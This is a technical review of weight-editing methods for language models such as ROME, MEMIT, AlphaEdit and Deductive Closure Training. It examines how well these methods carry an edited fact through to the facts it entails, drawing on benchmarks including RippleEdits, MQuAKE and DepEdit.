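# Weight-editing methods that carry a knowledge edit through to the facts it entails

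## Knowledge edits, entailed facts and how propagation is scored

A large language model holds many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts were wrong in the training text and others have since gone out of date, but retraining the whole model to correct a few of them takes too much compute. Knowledge editing takes less compute. It uses an editor, a procedure that changes the weights just enough that the model gives a new answer on one point and answers everything else as before.

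Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit as a change to the object, written as (s, r, o → o\*). For example, if an invented woman, Lena, gives up her Brazilian citizenship and becomes Japanese, the edit is (Lena, citizen of, Brazil → Japan). Reliability is the share of edits for which the model states the new fact when asked directly. Locality is the share of unrelated facts, such as the capital of Peru, for which the model's answer stays the same.

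Neither measure tests the facts that follow from the edit. Once Lena's citizenship is edited to Japanese, the answer to "Who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen?" changes from Brazil's president to Japan's emperor. The new answer is an entailed fact because it wasn't part of the requested edit but follows from it and the facts about Japan already stored in the model. This is a two-hop question because it chains two facts, and Japan, the unnamed link between them, is its bridge entity. Propagation is the extent to which an edited model correctly answers questions about entailed facts. Ripple effect is a broader term for any change that an edit causes in other facts, including unwanted ones.

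### Writing an edit into the weights

The simplest way to edit a fact is fine-tuning. The experimenter writes the new fact as an incomplete sentence, such as "Lena is a citizen of ...", and trains the model by gradient descent until it completes the sentence with "Japan". Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so training changes far fewer numbers.

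Locate-then-edit methods skip most of the training and compute the weight change. They treat the transformer's feed-forward layers as a key-value store. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editor MEMIT, describes the matrix W at the end of such a layer as mapping a key to a value. The key is a vector k that encodes the subject, and the value is a vector Wk that carries what the model has stored about that subject. For Lena, the procedure is as follows.

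1. Choose the layers. By measuring how much individual hidden states contribute to recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues settled on layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.
2. Compute the key. Run the model on Lena's name after several random openings, and average the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name.
3. Optimise a target. Add a vector to the hidden state at that token, in the last of the chosen layers, and adjust it by gradient descent until the model completes "Lena is a citizen of" with "Japan". The hidden state with this addition is the target.
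4. Solve for the weights. Going up through the layers, change each W so that it supplies its part of the target for Lena's key and still returns roughly the old values for the old keys.

The last step is a least-squares problem:

$$W_1=\arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \hat W k_i-m_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert \hat W k_i-m_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The first sum runs over the n associations already in the layer, each pairing a key k with a value m, and the second over the u new ones. It has a closed-form solution, W₁ = W₀ + Δ, with

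$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

Here the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and R is their target values minus the values that the old weights W₀ return. Nobody can list every old key, so C₀ represents them with a covariance statistic from a sample of text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the solution preserves old associations.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the forerunner of MEMIT, writes one fact at a time. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new association as an exact equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to least squares and so can solve for a batch of edits at once. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection that confines the weight change to the null space of the old keys, where it has no effect on them. This helps when edits accumulate. After 2,000 sequential edits, Llama 3 8B assigned the new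 object a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

These editors do well on the measures they were designed for. Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT. The model then scored 96.7% on the new facts and 89.7% on paraphrases of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

However, the objective has no term for the edit's consequences. Its new keys encode Lena and its new values encode Japan, but nothing in it encodes the head of state. The edit may do even worse on consequences stored under another subject's key. If the model has an entry for Lena's firm as Brazilian-owned, the first sum includes that entry among the associations to preserve.

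### RippleEdits

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) named the problem and tested it in the most detail. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph of triples and formally define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triples that the model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. This definition covers only the wanted changes. The size of the set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit because it also changes the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city, while giving the musician Prince another sibling would not be severe.

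The RippleEdits benchmark covers facts within two hops of the edit and sorts them under six criteria. Its examples about Prince concern an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to his siblings.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a property of the relation, such as symmetry, or by a rule linking relations | Nicholas Carminowe has Prince as a sibling |
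| Compositionality I | The edit chains with facts about its new object | Japan's emperor heads the state of which Lena is a citizen |
| Compositionality II | Facts that lead to the subject chain with the edit | The founder of Lena's firm is a citizen of Japan |
| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Where a relation admits several objects, the others stay | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
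| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that do not depend on the edit stay | Lena's mother is the same woman as before |

Cohen and colleagues drew the facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, using 54 relations for which they wrote question templates and logical rules by hand. They report 5K edits in their abstract, but the three subsets they describe total 4,000: 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. They made the random and popular edits deliberately false by replacing the true object with another of the same kind. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 test questions. The team checked 200 questions by hand and found all of them sound and 98.5% grammatical.

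They scored an editor only on edits that had succeeded, and only on questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so a low score should mean that the edit did not carry through to the facts it entails. ROME, MEMIT and MEND (a small network trained to turn fine-tuning gradients into edits) scored low, averaging between 38% and 66% across models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters.

Even those averages overstate how well the edits propagate, because they include subject aliasing, which asks for the edited fact itself under another name and never scored below 86.8%. On logical generalization, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8% for random facts and only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular edits are more severe because more facts depend on a well-known subject and have to change with it.

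The team read through 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model gave its pre-edit answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% and gave a different wrong answer in the remaining 34.5%.

In-context editing, a baseline that doesn't change the weights, had the best scores overall. It puts the new fact into the prompt, here as a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and then asks the question. On LLaMA it beat ROME by 29 points on average, and on logical generalization for popular facts it scored 57.2% against ROME's 22.0%. But with GPT-NeoX, on recent facts, it scored 29.0% on Compositionality I against ROME's 54.3%.

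Still, the result matters for every weight-editing method because it shows that a model can often work out the consequence of a new fact when that fact is in the prompt. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from how the edit changes the weights. This makes in-context editing a natural reference score for weight editors. It is an imperfect upper bound, though, because some models reject the new fact and decline to answer. On 100 logical-generalization questions, GPT-3 declined 49% of the time and LLaMA 28%.

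### MQuAKE and longer chains

In the same year, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test made up only of multi-hop questions. Each item is a chain of two to four facts in which the object of one is the subject of the next. In one chain, the creator of the film character WALL-E is Andrew Stanton, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The model should then answer "Beijing" when asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

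The main dataset has 9,218 such chains with invented edits, though most experiments use a subset of 3,000. A second dataset has 1,868 chains with real changes between 2021 and 2023. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. They had ChatGPT write three wordings of each question and counted an item as correct if the model answered any of the three correctly.

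The editing methods failed even under this lenient rule. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly. The table gives its scores after the invented edits, with each chain's edits applied separately.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | All single facts of the chain recalled | Multi-hop questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning (one layer) | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
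| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

After MEMIT, the model could recall every link of the chain individually in 91.3% of cases (middle column), but in most of those it still failed to combine them, so missing links can't explain most of the failures. Prompting the model to write out its reasoning helped more after ROME than after MEMIT, raising accuracy to 19.9% and 11.8% respectively, but both were still far below the 39.5% that the unedited model reached with the same prompt.

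A single multi-hop score does not distinguish between edits at different points in the chain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 two-hop questions with the edit in the first hop from 359 with the edit in the second, and scores the edited hop, the unedited hop and the whole question. The split matches the two compositionality criteria of RippleEdits. If the edit changes Lena's citizenship, "Who heads the state of which Lena is a citizen?" uses the edited fact in the first hop, and "Of which country is the founder of Lena's firm a citizen?" uses it in the second. Later work on reasoning steps also checks the bridge entity.

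### Baselines on newer models

The models in these first studies are old, and better ones may have closed the gap. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced *ChainEdit*, which derives extra edits from logical rules. They also tested the ordinary editors without it on the popular subset of RippleEdits, undoing each edit before making the next.

| Editor alone | Reliability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logical generalization, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Logical generalization, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
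|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 18.6% | 22.1% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 98.8% | 19.3% | 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 98.9% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
| LoRA | 100.0% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

MEMIT-Merge fixes MEMIT for batches that contain several facts about one subject. The fine-tuning row for Llama calls for caution because its scores are within 0.3 points of MEMIT-Merge's on all six reported measures, which is odd for two such different procedures, so LoRA is the safer fine-tuning baseline. Even without the fine-tuning row, the general pattern is that near-perfect reliability goes with logical generalization of about one in five.

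AlphaEdit's protection of old knowledge does little for propagation. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) tested MEMIT, AlphaEdit and their own method, SUIT, on 100 single edits from the popular subset. SUIT is a locate-then-edit method that narrows the key and target vectors to the directions relevant to the edit. On Logical Generalization, MEMIT scored 0.188, AlphaEdit 0.210 and SUIT 0.257. On Compositionality I, they scored 0.256, 0.482 and 0.497 respectively, and on Compositionality II all three scored exactly zero.

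Figures from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. MEMIT's logical generalization score is nearly the same in Park and colleagues (18.8%) and Dong and colleagues (18.6%), but its subject aliasing score is 13.1% in one paper and 75.7% in the other. The zero on Compositionality II is also hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues, whose GPT-2 runs gave MEMIT 39.1% on it, averaged over the three subsets. Differences in scoring, or in which questions and edits counted, may explain as much of this variation as the editors do. A method's gain is therefore best judged against the baseline in its own paper.

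Dong and colleagues also object to RippleEdits. Its expected answers come from Wikidata, so a model can draw a correct inference from the information it stores and still be marked wrong. For example, if the test derives someone's location from the city of their university, and the model stores a different city for that university, a correct inference counts as an error. To avoid this, they prepared three variants of the data. One drops questions that need facts the model lacks, one changes the expected answers to those that follow from the model's stored information, and one supplies the intermediate fact in the prompt.

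RippleEdits depends on handwritten rules. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to automate the rule-writing. They take the named entities in an existing editing dataset's questions, look them up in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, and collect the triples around them. The program AMIE3 then mines those triples for rules, and a language model turns the rules and triples into multi-hop questions. They report a gap of up to 24% between scores on edited facts and on entailed ones, for editors such as ROME and fine-tuning.

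That figure is weak evidence about propagation. The ROME runs use GPT-2 models, on which even the edited facts mostly fail. On one of the two datasets, GPT-2 medium gets a word-overlap score (F1) of 16.4 out of 100 on direct questions and 8.7 on the generated ones. The rules are a more serious problem, because a program that mines a graph finds regularities, which may not be entailments. In the leading example, an edit to the citizenship of the actress Valerie Hobson should also change her husband's nationality, because spouses usually share one. But one spouse's nationality doesn't follow from the other's, and the same rule would make Lena's husband Japanese along with her. An editor that correctly left the husband's nationality unchanged would be marked wrong.

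### The share of the gap recovered

Raw gains are hard to compare across models and benchmarks. Twenty points mean one thing when the model could at best gain thirty, and another when it could gain eighty. A simple ratio puts them on one scale:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{reference}-\text{before}}$$

"Before" is the propagation score with a standard editor alone, and "after" is the score once the method under study is added to that editor or replaces it. The reference is the score the model can reach when the new fact adds no particular difficulty. It could be either the model's score with the new fact in its prompt or its accuracy on the same chains with their original facts, before any edit.

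For MEMIT on GPT-J in MQuAKE, the before score is 7.0% and the reference score, measured on the original facts, is 40.5%. If a new method raised the edited model's score to 20%, it would recover (20 − 7.0) / (40.5 − 7.0) = 13 / 33.5, or about 39% of the gap. Measured against a perfect score, the same result would be 13 / 93, or 14%, and most of the remainder would be questions that GPT-J could not answer even about the original facts.

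The choice of reference can change the result substantially. Accuracy on original facts may set the bar too high, because the answer to a whole chain may have appeared in the model's training text, so the model never needed to join the links. In-context scores can set it too low when the model doesn't accept a false premise. The ratio is also unreliable when the reference and baseline scores are close. On logical generalization for popular facts, GPT-NeoX scored 36.4% with ROME and 37.5% with the fact in its prompt, so a method that added two points to ROME's score would "recover" 182% of the gap. The ratio also doesn't measure locality, so a method can recover most of the gap and still damage facts unrelated to the edit.

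## Which consequences should follow an edit, and which follow unaided

Every propagation score depends on a list of facts that should change with the edit. For the edit (Lena, citizen of, Brazil → Japan), Lena's head of state clearly belongs on the list. But suppose the model also stores that she lives in Recife and speaks Portuguese. The edit doesn't settle whether she has moved to Osaka or now speaks Japanese, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer to these questions is testing something the edit left open. We can work out by logic which facts should change, but it takes experiments to find out which ones do change when an editor writes only the requested fact.

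### Deduction anchors and editing boundaries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, attribute the ambiguity to unspecified background knowledge. They treat what a model knows as a set of propositions, K, and define three terms.

- The deductive closure of a set, B(K), contains every proposition that follows logically from it.
- The deduction anchor, A, is the part of K that the editor assumes to remain true throughout the edit.
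- The editing boundary is the closure of the anchor and the edit E together, B(A ∪ E).

To make the edit, delete every stored proposition whose negation lies inside the boundary, then add E and take the closure again:

$$D=\{p\in K\mid \neg p\in B(A\cup E)\},\qquad K'=B\big((K\setminus D)\cup E\big)$$

If the anchor contains "Japan's emperor heads the Japanese state", the boundary contains the new answer about Lena's head of state, which replaces the old one. Without that proposition, nothing about her head of state follows.

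The choice is harder when stored facts conflict with the edit only in combination. Suppose the model stores two facts, that Lena and her business partner Rui are compatriots and that Rui is Brazilian. After an edit changes Lena's citizenship from Brazilian to Japanese, either fact could still be true, but not both. If the anchor includes Rui's citizenship, the partners are no longer compatriots, but if it includes "Lena and Rui are compatriots", Rui becomes Japanese. Most people would keep Rui Brazilian, but nothing in the triple requires that.

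Liu and colleagues prove that two extreme choices of anchor always fail for edits like this one. With an empty anchor, which they attribute to most editing work, the boundary covers little more than paraphrases of the edit, so both facts about Rui remain and contradict it. The maximal anchor, which they attribute to RippleEdits, contains everything that doesn't contradict the edit on its own. It therefore includes both facts, and the contradiction is there from the start. They also prove that a consistent anchor exists, by going through the stored facts in order and keeping each one that fits with the edit and the facts already kept. A different order can give a different anchor.

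In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues expected a contradiction only to make a language model less confident, since two incompatible answers can't both have a probability above one half. They added a false sentence to the prompt, saying that one city was near another in a different country, and asked which country the first city was in. The highest answer probability was lower than with the question alone, and it seemed to fall further in models that reason better. This is weak evidence about weight editing, because the false sentence was in the prompt and not in the weights. The comparison prompt also had no extra sentence, so an odd but irrelevant one might have lowered confidence too.

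In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) reach a similar diagnosis from the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should take in new information. If a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both be Canadian or both come from somewhere else, and philosophers don't agree on how to choose among these possibilities. Hase and colleagues also object that an edit comes without a source or any surrounding conversation. In Lena's case, the triple is the same whether she changed citizenship last year or the model had been wrong about her all along, but only the second would give a reason to doubt that she was born in Brazil.

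### Describing an event instead of a triple

Liu and colleagues propose replacing the triple with a short description of an event, to supply the missing context. Lena's might read: "Lena, who has lived in Osaka since 2015, took Japanese citizenship last year and gave up her Brazilian one. She still speaks Portuguese at home." This answers several questions that the triple leaves open.

| Question about Lena | With the bare triple | With the event description |
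|---|---|---|
| Who heads her state? | Japan's emperor, given what the model stores about Japan | Japan's emperor |
| Where does she live? | Open | Osaka |
| What does she speak at home? | Open | Portuguese |
| Where was she born? | Open, since the model may have been wrong about her from the start | Same answer as before |
| What is her husband's citizenship? | Open | Open |

The benchmark starts from the 21,918 invented edits in CounterFact, an older editing dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo discarded those that no future event could bring about and wrote an event for each of the remaining 15,157. For 500 of them it also wrote five questions, including one that can't be answered from the description, so the correct answer is "I don't know". In the published sample, the violinist Toko Yasuda discovers the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. The model should correctly name the instrument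 she played until 2023, and should answer "I don't know" when asked how many hours a day she practises.

Before changing any weights, Liu and colleagues compared how confidently LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answered these questions with either the bare fact or the event in its prompt. The model was more confident with the event. Questions written from the events might favour them, so the team repeated the test with questions written from triples, and the model was again more confident with the event.

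For the weights they introduced a method named Self-Edit, which works as follows.

1. Prompt the unedited model to write questions about the event.
2. Put the event in its prompt and have it answer them, with "I don't know" where the event doesn't decide.
3. Fine-tune the model, without the event in its prompt, to respond to each question by reciting the event and then giving the answer.

The recited event was removed before scoring. ROME and MEMIT accept only triples, so GPT-3.5-turbo split each event into several triples for them. The table gives the scores on questions that the event decides. An automatic evaluator rated each output from 0 to 1 for agreement with the edit (consistency) and for fluency (naturalness).

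| Method, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Consistency, 1 event | Consistency, 59 events | Naturalness, 1 event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.833 |
| ROME | 0.344 | – | 0.655 |
| MEMIT | 0.342 | – | 0.630 |
| Fine-tuning on the event text | – | 0.347 | – |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.816 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.495 | 0.898 |

In the single-event comparison, Self-Edit closed about 45% of the gap between ROME and in-context editing, which puts the event in the prompt, even though Self-Edit's model had been fine-tuned on 100 events at once. When the prompt held 59 events, the most that would fit, in-context editing scored lower than Self-Edit.

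These figures show that a model can store an event through fine-tuning and use it to answer questions. They show less about propagation, because the description contains the answer to every answerable question in the published sample. The model never has to combine the event with another fact it has stored, as it must to name Lena's head of state.

Self-Edit was also poor at recognising which questions the event leaves undecided. In question answering, it identified 32.0% of them, and only 29.6% of its "I don't know" answers were correct. One question in five was undecided, so answering "I don't know" at random would have been correct 20% of the time.

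### Entailed facts and probable ones

An event description can't answer every question in advance, and some that it leaves open have likely answers. Most Japanese citizens speak Japanese, so the edit makes it more likely that Lena does, but doesn't entail it. A model that leaves Lena's language unchanged makes no logical error, though the probability it assigns may be wrong.

Hase and colleagues tried to measure such misjudgements against an exact standard. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about a semi-artificial world in which some properties depend on others, such as a person's occupation on their place of education. They fitted a Bayesian model to the corpus and used it to calculate how much an edit to the first property should shift belief about the second:

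$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\;p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

The subscript u marks the property that the edit changes, and d marks the one that depends on it. If Lena's language depended on her citizenship, the sum would run over the countries she might be a citizen of. For each country, it would multiply the proportion of citizens who speak Japanese by the probability that she is a citizen there. The edit moves almost all of the citizenship probability to Japan.

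The team then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the corpus and edited it with LoRA. On edits that changed the Bayesian model's answer about the dependent property, the edited transformer always gave the requested new fact but matched the Bayesian model's new answer only 1% of the time. Its accuracy on other subjects barely changed. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model might do better.

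Their standard is open to dispute. It predicts a person's occupation only from what people with the same education tend to do, and ignores what the corpus says about that person's own work. In their example, an edit changes where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied, and her occupation should then change from Hollywood producer to politician. A careful reader with direct evidence of her films would keep the old occupation. The 1% is therefore clear evidence that an edit to one property doesn't shift a correlated one, but it is less clear that the correlated property should have shifted in every case.

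Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also blur the distinction in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* Their leading example is an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio Syrian, after which they expect the model to conclude that he mainly speaks Arabic. As with the question about Lena's language, that answer is only probable, but they count it as the correct one.

### Gradient similarity as a predictor

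Qin and colleagues wanted to know why an edit reaches some related facts without help and misses others. They suspected that it depends on whether the model stores the two facts in the same weights. To estimate this, they used gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients for two facts:

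$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here x is the fact to edit, y a related fact, q and a the question and answer for each, and θ the model's weights. The idea has a basis in calculus. If training takes a small step of size η along the gradient for x, the probability of the answer to y changes by roughly

$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)$$

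This product is large when the two gradients point the same way and near zero when they are perpendicular. The argument applies only loosely to ROME and MEMIT, which don't follow the full gradient.

GradSim uses the answers from before the edit, such as "United States" and "English" for DiCaprio. It therefore estimates whether changing one fact will disturb the other, but not whether the second answer will become "Arabic".

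Qin and colleagues tested the measure on RippleEdits, mainly on its popular subset, with ROME and MEMIT as editors and GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B as models. They scored each entailed fact in three ways:

- the proportion of 50 sampled answers that contained the correct one;
- the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer after the edit;
- that rise divided by the rise for the edited fact itself.

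GradSim correlated positively with all three, with a Pearson coefficient of up to 0.85. The correlation held for the four RippleEdits criteria on which something should change, but there was no significant correlation for preservation and relation specificity, where the facts should stay the same.

The coefficient of 0.85 is the highest they report. The data in their plots fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits. Two separate clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either of them.

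They also looked at three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example after making DiCaprio Syrian | GradSim |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria" | Very high between the fact and its negation |
| Over-ripple | Asked which language he speaks, the model answers "Syria" | Much higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic" |
| Cross-lingual transfer | An edit made in English has little effect on the question in Chinese, or the reverse | Close to zero |

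Very low GradSim may explain why an edit fails to carry over to another language, but it doesn't explain the failures on negation. The abstract links both to low GradSim, yet similarity is high for negation. "Lena is a citizen of" and "Lena is not a citizen of" share nearly all their words and apparently rely on many of the same weights, so an edit that makes "Japan" likely after one also makes it likely after the other, even though the second change contradicts the first.

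Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and didn't establish a cause. Establishing one would require raising the gradient similarity of two facts, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether propagation improved. Without such a test, gradient similarity and propagation could both depend on a third factor, such as how often the two facts appeared together in the training text. Qin and colleagues also offer no method for improving propagation.

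In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found a better predictor of how far an edit spreads by replacing gradients with the cosine between two facts' hidden states at a single layer. They edited one fact at a time and measured how much the output changed for a second, unedited fact, using 1,000 pairs for each of three models and five editors. The rank correlation with the size of the change was 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim and 0.70 to 0.92 for the hidden-state cosine. In a second table, which should cover the same pairs, the cosine's correlation is only 0.62 to 0.71 on Llama 3, still higher than GradSim's there. The team also chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations.

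Even the better predictor measures only how much an answer changes, not whether the new answer is correct. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, treat such spread as damage because edits mostly disturb facts with similar embeddings, many of which are logically unrelated to the edit. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) adds that similarity between two facts' keys helps only when both facts need compatible changes.

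### If-then rules in DepEdit

In an earlier experiment, similarity in the weights turned out to be a poor guide to implication. Li, Arous and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Dependencies in Fact Editing for Language Models*, introduced DepEdit, a dataset with 530 if-then rules, each with two premises and a conclusion. For example, if a person comes from a city, and the city lies in a country, then the person comes from that country. Two crowd workers rated every rule, and the team kept those that both considered certain or likely to hold, so DepEdit includes probable consequences as well as strict ones.

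Li and colleagues first loaded a set of 29 facts into a model and checked what it had learned. They then changed the answers to 20 facts and asked about the conclusions that should change as a result. They repeated this for 1,106 sets of facts. The results below are for GPT-2 XL. The middle column shows results when editing and testing used the same question wording.

| Editor | Edited facts correct | Changed implications correct |
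|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.28% | 9.70% |
| MEND | 49.50% | 11.73% |
| MEMIT | 85.16% | 0.68% |
| Random choice among known answers | 5.06% | 8.65% |

Fine-tuning gives the clearest result. The fine-tuned model recalled 98.66% of the original facts and 99.28% of the edited ones, yet it got implications right about as often as random guessing would. MEMIT's score is harder to interpret because the model had learned only 34.14% of the original facts, so it often lacked one of the premises. For the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, also training on the if-then rule made no difference.

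A small model could usually make the inference. When Li and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to answer with both premises in its prompt, it got 84.35% of the changed implications right.

Li and colleagues also compared gradients, a year before GradSim. The average cosine was 0.77 between a fact and its paraphrase and 0.35 between two random facts. Between a premise and its implication it was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 between facts with similar wording. An edit to Lena's citizenship would therefore be about as likely to disturb a similarly worded fact about a stranger's citizenship as to reach the facts that follow about Lena. When they retrained MEND to carry edits through to implications, its score fell from 10.77% to 9.64%.

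They then moved the inference outside the weights. Their procedure, ForwChain, takes a new fact, queries the model for the other premise, applies the rule, and writes the conclusion into the model as a derived edit. With fine-tuning as the editor, this raised the score on changed implications from 9.70% to 86.28%, but the model still kept only 39.15% of the implications that should have stayed the same. With MEMIT, the score rose from 0.68% to only 22.06%, and the share of unchanged implications the model kept fell from 94.15% to 81.11%.

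A method for propagating edits therefore has to decide what follows from an edit and then write those consequences into the weights. It can decide using a knowledge graph, the model's own inferences with the new fact in its prompt, or logical rules, as Dong and colleagues do. In each case, it must leave Lena's husband and her language unchanged unless something determines them. A correct decision is not enough, since with the same rules fine-tuning reached 86% but MEMIT only 22%.

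## Training on implications the model generates itself

Li and colleagues' ForwChain can derive a consequence only if someone has written a rule for it. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for rules by having the language model write out a statement's consequences, then fine-tuning it on them.

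A model can often work out the consequences of a new fact when that fact is in its prompt. In-context editing relies on this ability, and so does Deductive Closure Training (DCT), which uses the model's conclusions as training text.

### How DCT decides what to train on

The procedure starts from a seed statement, s, which can be the model's own output, a sentence from a trusted source, or an edit.

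1. Generate. Show the model a few worked examples and have it list statements that the seed implies (the set I) and statements that contradict it (the set C). Together with the seed they form the set R.
2. Double-check, if wanted. Ask the model whether the seed really implies or contradicts each statement, with a short written discussion before the verdict. Discard the statement unless the model confirms the relation with high probability.
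3. Score. Show the model some statements labelled true or false, and read off the probability it gives to each label for every statement in R.
4. Choose. Of all the ways to label the statements that respect the implications and contradictions, take the most probable.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements labelled true.

Writing t for a statement's truth value (1 or 0) and T for a complete set of labels, the scoring step computes

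$$p(T\mid R)=\prod_{r\in R}p_{LM}(t_r\mid r)$$

The consistency of a labelling is

$$c(T)=\prod_{r\in I}\mathbf 1[t_s\rightarrow t_r]\;\prod_{r\in C}\mathbf 1[t_s\rightarrow\neg t_r]$$

where each factor is 1 unless the seed is true and the statement has the wrong label. DCT picks the labelling T\* that maximises c(T) · p(T | R), then adjusts the weights θ to maximise

$$\sum_{r\in R}t_r\,\log p_\theta(r)$$

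Suppose the model has generated the seed statement "Lena is a citizen of Japan", along with one implication, "Lena's head of state is Japan's emperor", and one contradiction, "Lena is a citizen of Brazil alone". Suppose also that it assigns these three statements probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8 of being true (invented figures). Each statement can be labelled true or false, so there are eight possible labellings.

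| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.144 | No |
| True | True | False | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 | No |
| True | False | False | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024 | Yes |
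| False | False | True | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224 | Yes |
| False | False | False | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056 | Yes |

Labelling each statement separately would mark both the seed and its contradiction as true. That labelling has probability 0.336, but the consistency factor rules it out. The most probable remaining labelling, at 0.224, marks the seed as false, so DCT would train the model on "Lena is a citizen of Brazil alone", even though the model had given the seed a probability above 0.5.

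The formula compares each generated statement with the seed but never with the other generated statements. If the seed is true, every other label follows from it, and if the seed is false, each statement takes whichever label is more likely. Generating more statements can therefore never raise the seed's chance of being labeled true, and it lowers that chance whenever the model rates an implication as probably false or a contradiction as probably true.

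The consistency step probably improves accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about entities, using Llama-2-7B and seeds the model had generated. With prompting alone, the model judged 71.7% of the claims correctly. Training on its own statements raised this to 77.5% without the consistency step and 83.5% with it, though each of the last two figures has a standard error of about 3 points.

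### When the seed is an edit

For an edit, Akyürek and colleagues fix the seed's truth value at 1. In the example this leaves one consistent labelling, with the implication true and the contradiction false. The model's probabilities no longer affect the labels, and rightly so, because the edit has to overcome the model's confidence in Lena's old citizenship. DCT drops the contradictions and trains on the edit and its implications.

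However, fixing the seed as true also removes a safeguard against mistaken implications. c(T) is then zero unless every generated implication is true as well, so a mistaken implication goes into the training text even if the model assigns it a low probability. Only the optional double-check can remove it, and none of the published editing results use that check.

The double-check also discards many valid statements. Akyürek and colleagues read 100 statements that the model had generated from CREAK claims and judged 74 of them valid. The check removed 20 of the 26 invalid statements but also 47 of the 74 valid ones, leaving 33 statements, of which 27 were valid.

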